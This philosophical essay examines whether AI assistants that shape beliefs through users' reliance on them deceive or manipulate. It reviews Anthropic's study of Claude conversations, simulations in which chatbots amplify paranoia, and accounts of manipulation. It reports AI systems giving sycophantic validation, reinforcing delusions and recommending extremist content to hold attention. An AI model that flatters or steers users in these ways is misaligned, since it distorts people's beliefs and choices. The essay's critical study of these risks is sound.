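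Experiments show what can happen when researchers design the questions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what people actually do with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors work elsewhere. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone worse placed to run her own life:

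- *reality distortion*, when she could come away with false beliefs about the world;
- *value judgment distortion*, when she hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether she is a good person;
- *action distortion*, when she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as the wording of a message to a partner.

They say they measured *potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" in each category.

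Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300, making it the most common of the three categories at that level. Each of the other two had severe ratings in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential in some category, compared with under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

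The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the person seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs of action distortion, such as someone regretting a message that Claude had drafted. These rates are probably too low, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

Conversations most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, followed by unwarranted precision, such as giving a percentage for something nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. This pattern points towards flattery more than reliance on false information, but the rating scheme may have contributed to it. The scheme gave sycophancy as an example of mild reality distortion and the confirmation of delusions as an example of severe distortion, so a model following it would tend to find a lot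 of both.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, perhaps because the user had noticed that something had gone wrong.

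People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have scored a more challenging reply. In the same data, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute this to any one cause. New models came out during the period, but users may also have changed or become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

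### A developer marking its own work

Anthropic had an interest in finding low rates, though it published results that reflect badly on its product. The researchers released their rating instructions so that other companies could use them, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's ratings because the conversations are private.

Using Claude to rate Claude creates a separate problem. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a closely related model did the rating. If both models had learned from similar training that a certain kind of reassurance is helpful, the rater would tend to pass it. The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level, but this is a forgiving test on a four-level scale. A rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer in all but the severe cases.

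Small error rates matter more when the events being counted are rare. If the rater wrongly labeled a hypothetical 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have let through. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

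The study also measured *reliance and dependency*, meaning difficulty functioning without the chatbot. Conversations rated higher on this had more potential for distortion and more signs that distortion had happened. But the same model rated both reliance and distortion from the same transcript, so it might have rated a worrying conversation high on everything. The study also didn't vary how much people relied on Claude, so reliance may not have caused the distortion. Someone in a crisis may rely on Claude heavily and also hold beliefs that she would have held anyway.

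Ana's year of crime news would be hard to detect by this method because the researchers examined conversations one at a time, and her picture of the town changed over hundreds of them. Each answer is accurate, she shows no distress, and each conversation looks harmless. Low rates of severe distortion therefore don't rule out a great deal of influence through selection.

### Beliefs that grow by going back and forth

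When a person and a chatbot each take the other's words as support, a belief can strengthen with no new evidence. Suppose Ana is 60% sure that her neighbour has complained about her to the council, and she thinks her assistant is right about such things 80% of the time. The assistant agrees with her. If she treats this as evidence, she should become 86% sure. If she asks again and counts its second agreement as new evidence, she reaches 96%. But if the assistant would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement was not evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

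The extra confidence requires both reliance and agreement, like the 5 points in the second version of the invented table. A person who thought the assistant's opinion worthless would stay at 60% if she responded only to the evidence, and someone who relied on an assistant that could disagree with her would sometimes be corrected.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a process they call *bidirectional belief amplification*. (A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) On their account, a user expresses a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user comes to hold it more firmly. Her next messages then become part of the text the chatbot responds to, which pulls its replies further in the same direction.

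The researchers expect some people with mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so in the example they would raise their confidence too far each time the chatbot agreed. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject her, and so see fewer people who might question her beliefs. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but such cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness or an existing illness led the person to it.

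To test the mechanism, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulations are useful evidence of how a chatbot may respond to paranoid messages, since a real chatbot wrote the replies. They are much weaker evidence about people, because no people took part and a model playing a paranoid user may write what paranoid characters say in stories.

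The theory gives an important role to users' feeling that they have a relationship with the chatbot, but there is little evidence for this. Dohnány and colleagues cite one study of general knowledge in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. That fits reliance on a competent source better than attachment to a companion. However, findings about general knowledge may not apply well to beliefs about one's neighbours, where people are likely to want a sympathetic listener more.

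Cause and effect are hard to establish in longer studies. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, but people chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to more use as easily as the reverse.

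### Which results can be credited to reliance

The studies can be compared by what the researchers varied and by what else might explain the result:

| Study | What varied | What else might explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to brief answers, nearly all wrong | Having an answer ready to hand, or its fluency |
| Jones and colleagues | The assistant's record, and conversations or one-line answers | Better arguments for right answers |
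| Shaw and Nave | Access to the chatbot, and whether it was right | The explanations, and the pull of the tempting answer |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement with the user | The comfort of being told one is right |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | The users' circumstances and existing beliefs, and errors by the rater |
| Dohnány and colleagues | The paranoia of simulated characters | The model's idea of how a paranoid person talks |

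The film questions isolate reliance best. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give the best reason to think that trust has its own effect, because people's willingness to follow an assistant changed with what they learned about its record. The puzzles and the agreeable chatbots mix reliance with other influences, and the Claude conversations and the simulations can't separate reliance from those influences at all.

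Even the experiment with film questions measures reliance by giving people false answers. An experiment closer to Ana's case would apply the counterfactual test to accurate local news. For a month, the assistant would show half the readers more crime stories and the other half more stories about council business. Researchers would then tell some readers in each half how the assistant had chosen the stories, which would show whether those readers had been relying on it for a fair sample.

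## Whether influence by reliance is deception or manipulation

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that crime-heavy news changed readers' picture of the town only when they believed it was a fair sample. That would be good evidence that reliance caused the change. People could still disagree about whether the assistant had deceived or manipulated its readers, because both words have several definitions, and Ana's case fits some of them but not others.

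### Deceiving with true statements

Deception, as ordinarily defined, requires an intent to mislead. Ana may be right that crime is the town's main problem, and even if she is wrong, nobody meant to mislead her, so she has not been deceived.

She is wrong, though, to suppose that each answer covers what mattered in town the day before. The assistant never claimed that it did, but people can deceive without claiming anything false. A man selling his house might truthfully tell a buyer that the roof is new and the boiler works perfectly, without mentioning that the cellar floods every winter. The buyer takes his list as a fair account of the house's condition, as he meant her to. He could mislead her nearly as well through emphasis, by mentioning the cellar once in passing and then talking about the roof for ten minutes.

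If the seller didn't know that the cellar flooded, the buyer would form the same false belief, but he wouldn't have deceived her. Likewise, nobody is deceiving Ana as long as nobody means her to take the answers as complete. But if the company learned that most users think the answers cover everything important, saw that this belief keeps them subscribing, and decided to say nothing, it would be deceiving them about the assistant, though not about the town. The company could reply that it didn't cause the belief and only left it uncorrected, but a seller who knew about the flooding could say the same about the buyer's belief that the cellar is dry.

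Under functional definitions, a feature is deceptive if it exists because it misleads, whether or not anyone intended it to. Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchids intend nothing, but their flowers look that way because the resemblance has fooled wasps for many generations. In this sense, Ana's assistant would deceive her if its training had favoured lopsided answers because users who took them for complete rated them higher. In her story, the answers are lopsided because the local websites are, not because of her false supposition.

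Both kinds of definition have a drawback. If deception requires a purpose, a system that nobody meant to be misleading could mislead millions of people without deceiving any of them. A definition that requires only a function is hard to apply, because it depends on finding out why a model behaves as it does, which the people who trained it often can't do.

Some philosophers think manipulation always involves deception. The political theorist Robert Goodin held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as only one way to manipulate. Someone might get his partner to clean the house by lying that her mother is coming to visit, or by playing on her guilt.

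### Influence that stays hidden

Susser and colleagues' full definition of manipulation is intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them, so not all hidden influence counts. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected her.

The influence on Ana is hidden from her. If she asked herself why she ranks crime first, she would remember the burglaries, but she couldn't remember council votes she had never heard about. Her unawareness also helps the influence work, because she could correct for the selection if she knew about it. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that has the desired effect only because she is unaware of it. Ana's case nearly fits this description, except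 that nobody desired the effect.

For the same reason, her case doesn't meet the full definition. Nobody intends to influence her view of the town, and nobody has picked out a weakness to exploit. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". If Ana saw a tally of the year's stories, she might feel foolish, or annoyed that the company had never mentioned the imbalance. She would feel played only if she thought someone had manipulated her, as she might if a leaked memo showed that the company had added crime stories to sell doorbell cameras.

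Their discussion of nudges casts a little doubt on this verdict. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to think about what they buy. But they find it plausible that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it works outside awareness and exploits a bias. Each of Ana's news items is like a label, but the overall mix affects her more like the placement of the food. The difference is that the cafeteria manager placed the food to change what people eat.

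Much manipulation isn't hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what she wants and how she means to get it. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, but that's hard to believe of a teenager who keeps asking for the same thing.

The definition also depends heavily on intention. If Ana's mother often talked about burglars, her talk might have affected Ana for decades without either of them noticing, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires hiding the intention, not the influence. On their view, the case is even further from manipulation, because there is no intention that could be hidden.

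### Interfering with someone's reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes other accounts, which define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. Moti Gorin calls it influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo, in a 2025 paper, defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

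Ana could fall short in either of Renzo's ways. Suppose she votes for the candidate who promises more police patrols. If the buses matter more to her life and another candidate would restore them, she has failed to do what she had reason to do. If her candidate happens to have the best plan for the buses, she has voted for the right person for the wrong reason. But she hasn't been manipulated on either account, because the interference wasn't deliberate.

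The fact that she asked the questions and drew the conclusion herself doesn't show that she hasn't been manipulated. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit their target's ability to reason and act, so they need the target to draw conclusions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.

Accounts of this kind also need to specify which reasons they mean. If Ana's reasons are the information she has, she responds to them quite sensibly, and nothing has interfered with her reasoning. If her reasons are the facts about her town, including the cuts to the buses, the account needs the word "deliberately", because without it a local history that left out an important strike would count as manipulating its readers.

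### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and a pattern of attention falls short if it gives too much weight to something less relevant to the choice at hand. If the buses matter more than crime, Ana's attention falls short in this way. But nobody has tried to misdirect it, so by Noggle's definition she has not been manipulated.

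Anne Barnhill's similar definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes it, doesn't mention an attempt. It defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she falls short of these ideals in ways typically against her interests. Read literally, the definition implies that the assistant manipulates Ana if the buses matter more than crime, but not if crime is the worse problem. This is odd, because the same answers, selected in the same way, could become manipulative just because the council cancelled a bus route.

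These *trickery* accounts don't easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which needn't trick anyone. Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear that refusing would upset her. Ana is under no such pressure. The assistant won't act hurt if she doubts an answer, and although checking it might take her an evening with the council minutes, nobody made checking slow to keep her relying on the assistant. The absence of pressure does little to rule out manipulation, however, since most philosophers who write about pressure think it is only one form of manipulation.

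In 2025 Noggle defined manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, a definition that covers both groups. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of this definition doesn't mention an attempt, so the definition might apply to Ana, who mistakenly takes the answers for a fair sample.

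It then matters whether the assistant caused this mistake. She may have picked it up from newspapers, whose editors do try to put important stories first. But an answer that opens with "Here's what happened in town yesterday" encourages her to think the list is complete. That wording also comes close to suggesting something false, which would make it doubtful that she was influenced through reliance alone.

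The definition may not cover pressure as well as Noggle hopes. A parent who buys the phone after nine requests might have sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money. The teenager has still manipulated the parent, even though the parent hasn't made an obvious mistake.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account is the most likely to count Ana's case as manipulation. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by means that weren't chosen to reveal reasons to the person influenced. He borrows an example from Gorin in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election, and would have used slogans if those had worked better. On Klenk's view, she is acting manipulatively even if all her arguments are good.

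The goal can be a system's function, even if nobody intended it. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping people subscribed, whatever its designers had in mind. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and it recommends an extremist video if that keeps them watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch it.

Whether Ana's assistant manipulates her therefore depends on its function. If it exists to answer her questions, it selects items because they are true and about yesterday, which gives her good reasons for what she believes about that day. It doesn't aim to influence her view of the town's main problem, so any effect on that view is accidental, and Klenk's definition excludes accidental influence. But a company usually also wants its assistant to keep customers. If crime stories appear in the answers because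 they keep people reading, the assistant manipulates Ana by Klenk's definition, even though every story is true and the company has no opinion about crime.

An assistant like that could still meet all three conditions for a reliance-only case, since it would aim to influence Ana's attention but not her views. So on Klenk's account, influence can be manipulative even when it works entirely through reliance on true statements.

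Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. An assistant designed to show Ana how her town was doing would surely have mentioned the vote to end the evening buses, so her assistant seems to fail the test. But a weather app that gives the temperature and not the wind also seems to fail if she uses it to choose a coat. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

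### A matter of degree

Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. How well this image fits depends on several features:

- an intention to influence the person in that way;
- getting into her head;
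- exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities;
- a lack of transparency;
- effects she doesn't want;
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

The influence on Ana isn't transparent, and she probably wouldn't want its effects. It also departs somewhat from what people expect of a news summary. But nobody intends to operate her like a machine, and relying on a usually accurate source isn't much of a vulnerability. Her case therefore falls towards the innocent end of Cohen's scale, though not at the very end.

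This seems the most natural description so far, but it doesn't settle how manipulative the case is or whether anything is wrong with it. Cohen gives no formula for combining the features, so two people could agree about every feature and still disagree about how manipulative the case is. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, since it includes kindnesses such as using a little charm to put an insecure guest at ease.

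Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, people should worry less about how to define manipulation and instead identify the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative, then ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. In Ana's case, that feature is a selection she can't see.

### Can a machine manipulate without meaning to?

Most of these verdicts depended on intention. If manipulation always requires an intention, and Ana's assistant has none, then it can't manipulate her by itself. Many people find that hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that young children can behave manipulatively before they are capable of complicated intentions.

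One response is to weaken the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels have neglected her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. But Joan wants her relatives' attention, whereas Ana's assistant, as far as anyone knows, doesn't want anything from Ana.

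Another response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues summarise a view they developed in *Manipulative Machines* (2022). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that people will find interesting. It learns to show extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer never expected this, so he isn't manipulating anyone, but the algorithm seems to be.

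But defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses rational decision-making would include far too much. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with. He is suddenly desperate for a drink. The stranger's face has affected him without giving him any reason to drink, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

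They therefore add that a feature is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way is part of the reason it exists. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching, which is the same kind of explanation as the one for the orchid's flowers. The stranger's effect on Daniel, however, doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks the way it does.

The crime-heavy mix in Ana's answers looks more like the stranger's face. If the local websites had been full of gardening news, the assistant would have passed that on instead. But the websites may publish so much crime news because it attracts clicks. If so, crime's appeal to readers is indirectly part of the reason for Ana's mix, and Pepp and colleagues' examples don't show whether an indirect role is enough. It's also unclear that reading about a burglary out of curiosity, or drawing conclusions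 from a sample one takes to be fair, bypasses rational decision-making.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, defines manipulation in terms of the person affected, which avoids the question of what a machine can intend. He holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. If she had been, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came by it. If he had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him.

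On this account, whether Ana was manipulated depends on whether she was entitled to a fair sample, not on whether she is right about crime. She has some claim to one if the company advertises "everything that matters in your town", but if it offers "a few stories from local websites", her belief is more like one that came from a dream. Critics can point to cases that seem manipulative but involve no injustice, such as flirting, or experiments on people who have agreed to be manipulated. Klenk replies that even a small injustice is enough, which makes the account harder to refute but less informative.

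A person may also manipulate others through an honest AI assistant, as writers of fake reviews do through software that summarises them. If a burglar-alarm company published accurate press releases about every break-in, knowing that assistants would pick them up, it would be trying to influence Ana, but her assistant would be no more manipulative than before.

Here are the verdicts on the original case:

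| Account | Is it deception or manipulation? | Reason | Difficulty with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional deception | No | Nobody means Ana to believe anything false | Excludes machines that mislead without anyone intending it |
| Functional deception | No | Her false supposition doesn't explain the mix | The causes of a model's behaviour are hard to establish |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | The influence is hidden but not intended | Nagging isn't hidden |
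| Failure to track reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | No | The interference isn't deliberate | Unclear which reasons count |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Nobody attempts to misdirect her attention | Nagging needn't involve a trick |
| Pressure | No | Disbelief costs her nothing | Covers only some manipulation |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Perhaps | The assistant may have encouraged her mistake about coverage | Giving in to pressure can be sensible |
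| Indifference (Klenk) | Only if the mix serves a goal such as keeping her attention | A function can replace an intention | May count too many AI systems |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | To a small degree | Some features are present | No rule for weighing the features |
| Function without intention (Pepp and colleagues) | Probably not | The mix doesn't exist because of its effect on her | Unclear how far back to look for causes |
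| Injustice (Klenk) | Only if she was owed a fair sample | An injustice must explain her belief | Flirting seems to involve no injustice |

### How the reliance began

All these verdicts concern how the assistant affects Ana once she relies on it. Someone could accept every "no" in the table and still object to how she came to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. Suppose a man convinces his sister that she is hopeless with money, which she isn't, and she asks him to choose her pension. His advice is excellent and he explains it honestly, but she relies on it because he manipulated her.

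An assistant could do something similar without saying anything false. In Ana's first week, it might have given her a daily quiz on local news, with questions that almost nobody could answer. After scoring one out of ten a few times, she might have stopped trusting her own sense of what was going on. If everything the assistant told her since then had been accurate, her case could still meet the three conditions, at least on the narrow reading of "misleading". The company would have intended her to rely on the assistant, but not to hold any particular views about the town. The conditions describe how influence operates, so a case can meet them even if the reliance behind it didn't begin innocently.

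Reliance that began through deception or manipulation can later gain a new basis. Ana's would if she compared the assistant's answers with the council minutes for six months, found them sound and kept using it. One way to check is to ask whether she would still rely on the assistant if she learned that the quiz had been impossible.

### Is trust in chatbots always unearned?

Some recent work suggests that people may rarely have good grounds when they begin relying on chatbots. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, starts from the psychological theory of *epistemic vigilance*, according to which people constantly check what they hear for reasons to doubt it and provisionally accept it if they find none. Someone who talks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, and someone who gives patient, friendly help has usually made an effort. A language model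 is fluent whether it is right or wrong, and its friendliness takes no effort. It also earns no commission, so people lack one of their usual reasons for suspicion.

Maynard calls these features *honest non-signals*. They are real features of the system, but they don't carry the information they would carry in a person. He compares them with advertising slogans, which people have learned to ignore because anyone can write one. A chatbot can produce a fluent answer just as easily, but the answer looks as if it took effort.

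Part of this hypothesis has good evidence behind it. People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, and Maynard cites experiments in which this happened even when people knew better or had been warned. But he acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis as a whole. He expects the effect to be weaker when people get clear feedback about errors, know the subject well or compare several sources.

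Chatbots that display their reasoning may gain further trust. Many models generate intermediate text before they answer, which can make the answer more accurate. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that users often see only a summary or a label such as "evaluating". They argue that displayed reasoning makes a chatbot appear to think, and that a general belief that machines are superior then makes it seem worth deferring to. They describe a medical study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

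Lack and colleagues present an argument, not a new experiment, and they don't claim that displayed reasoning always makes people defer. They also cite work in which experienced doctors were better than lay people at resisting wrong advice that came with explanations.

If people do trust chatbots for these reasons, much of that trust is unearned, though that doesn't mean anyone has manipulated them into it. People trust a man with an honest face more than they should, but he hasn't manipulated them by having one. Pepp and colleagues' condition helps to separate the cases. A model is fluent largely because it learned to predict text, and it would be fluent even if nobody trusted it for that. Warmth is more suspect, because developers train models on people's ratings, and people like warm answers. Whether displayed reasoning is manipulative depends on whether the company shows it to help users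 find mistakes or because it makes them more confident in the product.

Some trust in machines is earned. Lack and colleagues themselves give the example of a washing machine that predicts when a cycle will end. Its owner finds out every time whether the prediction was right and soon learns how far to rely on it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because well-run trials have shown that they work. Fluency needn't prevent people from learning how far to rely on a machine. In the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people who got feedback learned whether to follow the chatbots, even though the chatbots were fluent.

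But a track record supports trust only in what it covers. If Ana has checked a dozen of the assistant's burglary reports and found them all accurate, she has good reason to believe the next one, but almost none to think that the assistant reports everything important. Lack and colleagues describe a similar error, in which people see a system do well at a narrow task and infer that it is competent more generally. Ana seems to have trusted the assistant's choice of which facts to report because it had been right about individual facts.

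## What could be wrong with influence by reliance

If Ana's assistant has neither deceived nor manipulated her, and she began relying on it for innocent reasons, perhaps nothing is wrong with its influence. People who hire a mountain guide let him decide where they step, and nobody thinks less of them for it. But someone could still object that Ana has less control over her beliefs than she used to, or that a company now has too much power over what she and her neighbours believe.

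### Good reasons to rely

The best argument for relying on others comes from the philosophy of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. The anarchist philosopher Robert Wolff thought nothing could, claiming that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy (Gur 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*). Raz's answer is the *service conception*, on which an authority is legitimate if it serves the people who follow it, by helping them act on the reasons they already have better than they would by relying on their own judgement. A climber, for example, has reason to stay out of crevasses. If her guide spots them more reliably than she does, she is using her reason well when she steps where he tells her to.

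Raz's theory is about what to do rather than what to believe, so it doesn't directly cover Ana's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a practical authority's directives give people reasons for action, not for belief, and Ana's assistant doesn't issue any directives. But the theory extends fairly easily, and Zagzebski's account of deference applies a similar idea to belief. Ana has reason to want an accurate picture of her town, and the assistant serves her if she gets a more accurate one by relying on it than by finding things out herself.

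Refusing to rely on anyone would leave her knowing much less. Suppose she has half an hour each morning, enough to investigate one story thoroughly or read the assistant's account of four. After a year she would have investigated 365 stories or read accounts of 1,460. Even if 5% of those accounts were wrong, relying on the assistant would give her nearly 1,400 true beliefs instead of 365. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle unaided. Someone who turns down all help may keep her independence but lose her *agency*, meaning her ability to act effectively.

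This argument has to be made separately for each kind of question. The assistant may serve Ana well when she asks whether there was a burglary in Mill Street, but badly when she asks what her town's main problem is. Raz adds a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might pick a better husband for Ana than she would, but most people would still want to choose their own. Ranking the town's problems may be partly like this, because it depends on how much she values feeling safe at home compared with being able to attend an evening class. She also never chose to let the assistant settle that question for her.

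### Control over one's own beliefs

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI can weaken *epistemic agency*, people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. He adapts an example from Patrick Bondy about Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She learns there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it.

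AI might hinder Claire even if nobody is using it to spread propaganda. The systems that choose what she sees may leave out people who disagree with her, perhaps by accident, and so put her in what Nguyen calls an *epistemic bubble*. They may also give her statistics when she needs an explanation. If she reads that white people in her society are more successful on average, she may take this as support for her old belief, although the figure, which could be accurate, doesn't show what causes the difference.

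Coeckelbergh's complaint is about what happens when a person wants to revise a belief and finds it hard. He doesn't think Claire has lost her free will. He compares her situation to a nudge, since she can still change her mind but keeping the belief takes less work. He also doesn't think people should question all their beliefs all the time. Someone telling her partner that she loves him needn't examine at that moment whether she does.

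Ana is better off than Claire in one respect. If she asks her assistant about the evening buses, it will tell her about the council's vote. So it would be quite easy to change her mind once she thought to ask, but nothing in her morning news gives her a reason to.

Coeckelbergh's argument rests on an imagined case, and he doesn't measure how much harder AI makes it to revise a belief. Claire's upbringing would have made her belief hard to shake even without AI, so we should compare her with how she would have done without it, which might have been worse. Coeckelbergh mentions the view that the internet can increase epistemic agency by making information more widely available, and Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations relied on argument as well as trust, but they show that AI doesn't always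 make beliefs harder to change.

Koralus has a different test for whether a changed belief is still a person's own. It is hers if, by her own judgment, it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He calls this state *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). Anyone can raise the questions, and she needn't actually have considered them all.

His example is ordering dinner in a hurry. He picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would have after long reflection. But if the app tells him what is most popular in his area today, he may order that instead because he is afraid of missing out, a reason he would reject if he thought about it. The message is true and nobody has forced him, but the second choice is less his own than the first.

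The same test applies to Ana. Suppose someone asks her how many homes burglars broke into last year and how many people used the evening buses, and she learns the answers are 40 and 600. She might still rank crime first, perhaps because she thinks a burglary does far more harm than a cancelled bus. Her view would then be her own, even though the assistant's mix of stories led her to it. If she would drop the view on learning the numbers, it was never her own in Koralus's sense. This test seems to me more useful than asking how much control she has, because it explains why some influence through reliance is harmless.

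The test depends on which questions are appropriate. Scientists have to ask whether their instruments work, but they don't first have to rule out that a demon is deceiving them. Koralus accepts that nobody can permanently settle which questions are appropriate, and leaves it to communities of people trying to find the truth. That is less reassuring if most people in Ana's town use the same assistant, since their sense of which questions matter may come from it too.

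Koralus wants AI systems to behave more like good philosophy tutors, who make sure that a student has considered the main questions but don't push her towards a conclusion. The tutor still has influence, because her own views guide which questions she raises, but the student can answer them differently from her and often does. Ana's assistant might ask her once a month whether she would like to see what its answers had left out. Koralus argues for this design but reports no experiment on whether such a system would protect anyone's judgement.

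### Would Ana endorse her reliance?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If she would be happy with this arrangement after thinking it over, it is hard to see how it threatens her autonomy.

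Much the same could be true of news. Suppose a nurse knows that her AI assistant leaves most council business out of the news it gives her, and she likes it that way because she is tired in the mornings. She has as much control over her beliefs as someone who throws away the sports pages.

Ana would probably endorse getting her news from an assistant too. But she could do that without endorsing how the overall mix of stories, which she has never seen, affects her priorities. Unlike the person who asks for code, Ana doesn't know what she isn't learning. Her endorsement would count for much more if she gave it after comparing a tally of the year's stories with the council's minutes.

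Even then, the assistant may have influenced the standards she uses. After a year of burglaries, she might look at the tally and say that the assistant was right to concentrate on what matters. Koralus similarly worries that people who use AI to make decisions may come to share its criteria and then use those criteria to decide whether to keep using it. Such influence can't disqualify every endorsement, because everyone gets their standards from somewhere, often from their parents. But when Ana reflects, she could also draw on other sources, such as a neighbour who takes the evening bus. If she still endorsed her reliance after talking to him, we would have less reason to think she was only repeating what the assistant had taught her.

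In practice, someone has to predict what Ana would endorse, usually the company or its model. A company that makes money from subscriptions may be too ready to predict that people would endorse whatever keeps them subscribing. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) have the opposite worry. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, they argue that companies and regulators often assume that people with a close relationship to an AI system are confused, and then treat what those people say about it as a symptom. The remedy for both mistakes is to show people what they are relying on and ask whether they endorse it.

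### Power that nobody uses

Ana could be fully informed about her reliance, endorse it, and still be in someone else's power. According to Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, someone *dominates* a person if he can interfere in her choices and she has no way to check that power, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may spend his days as he likes and be content, but he isn't free, because he can do so only as long as the master allows it.

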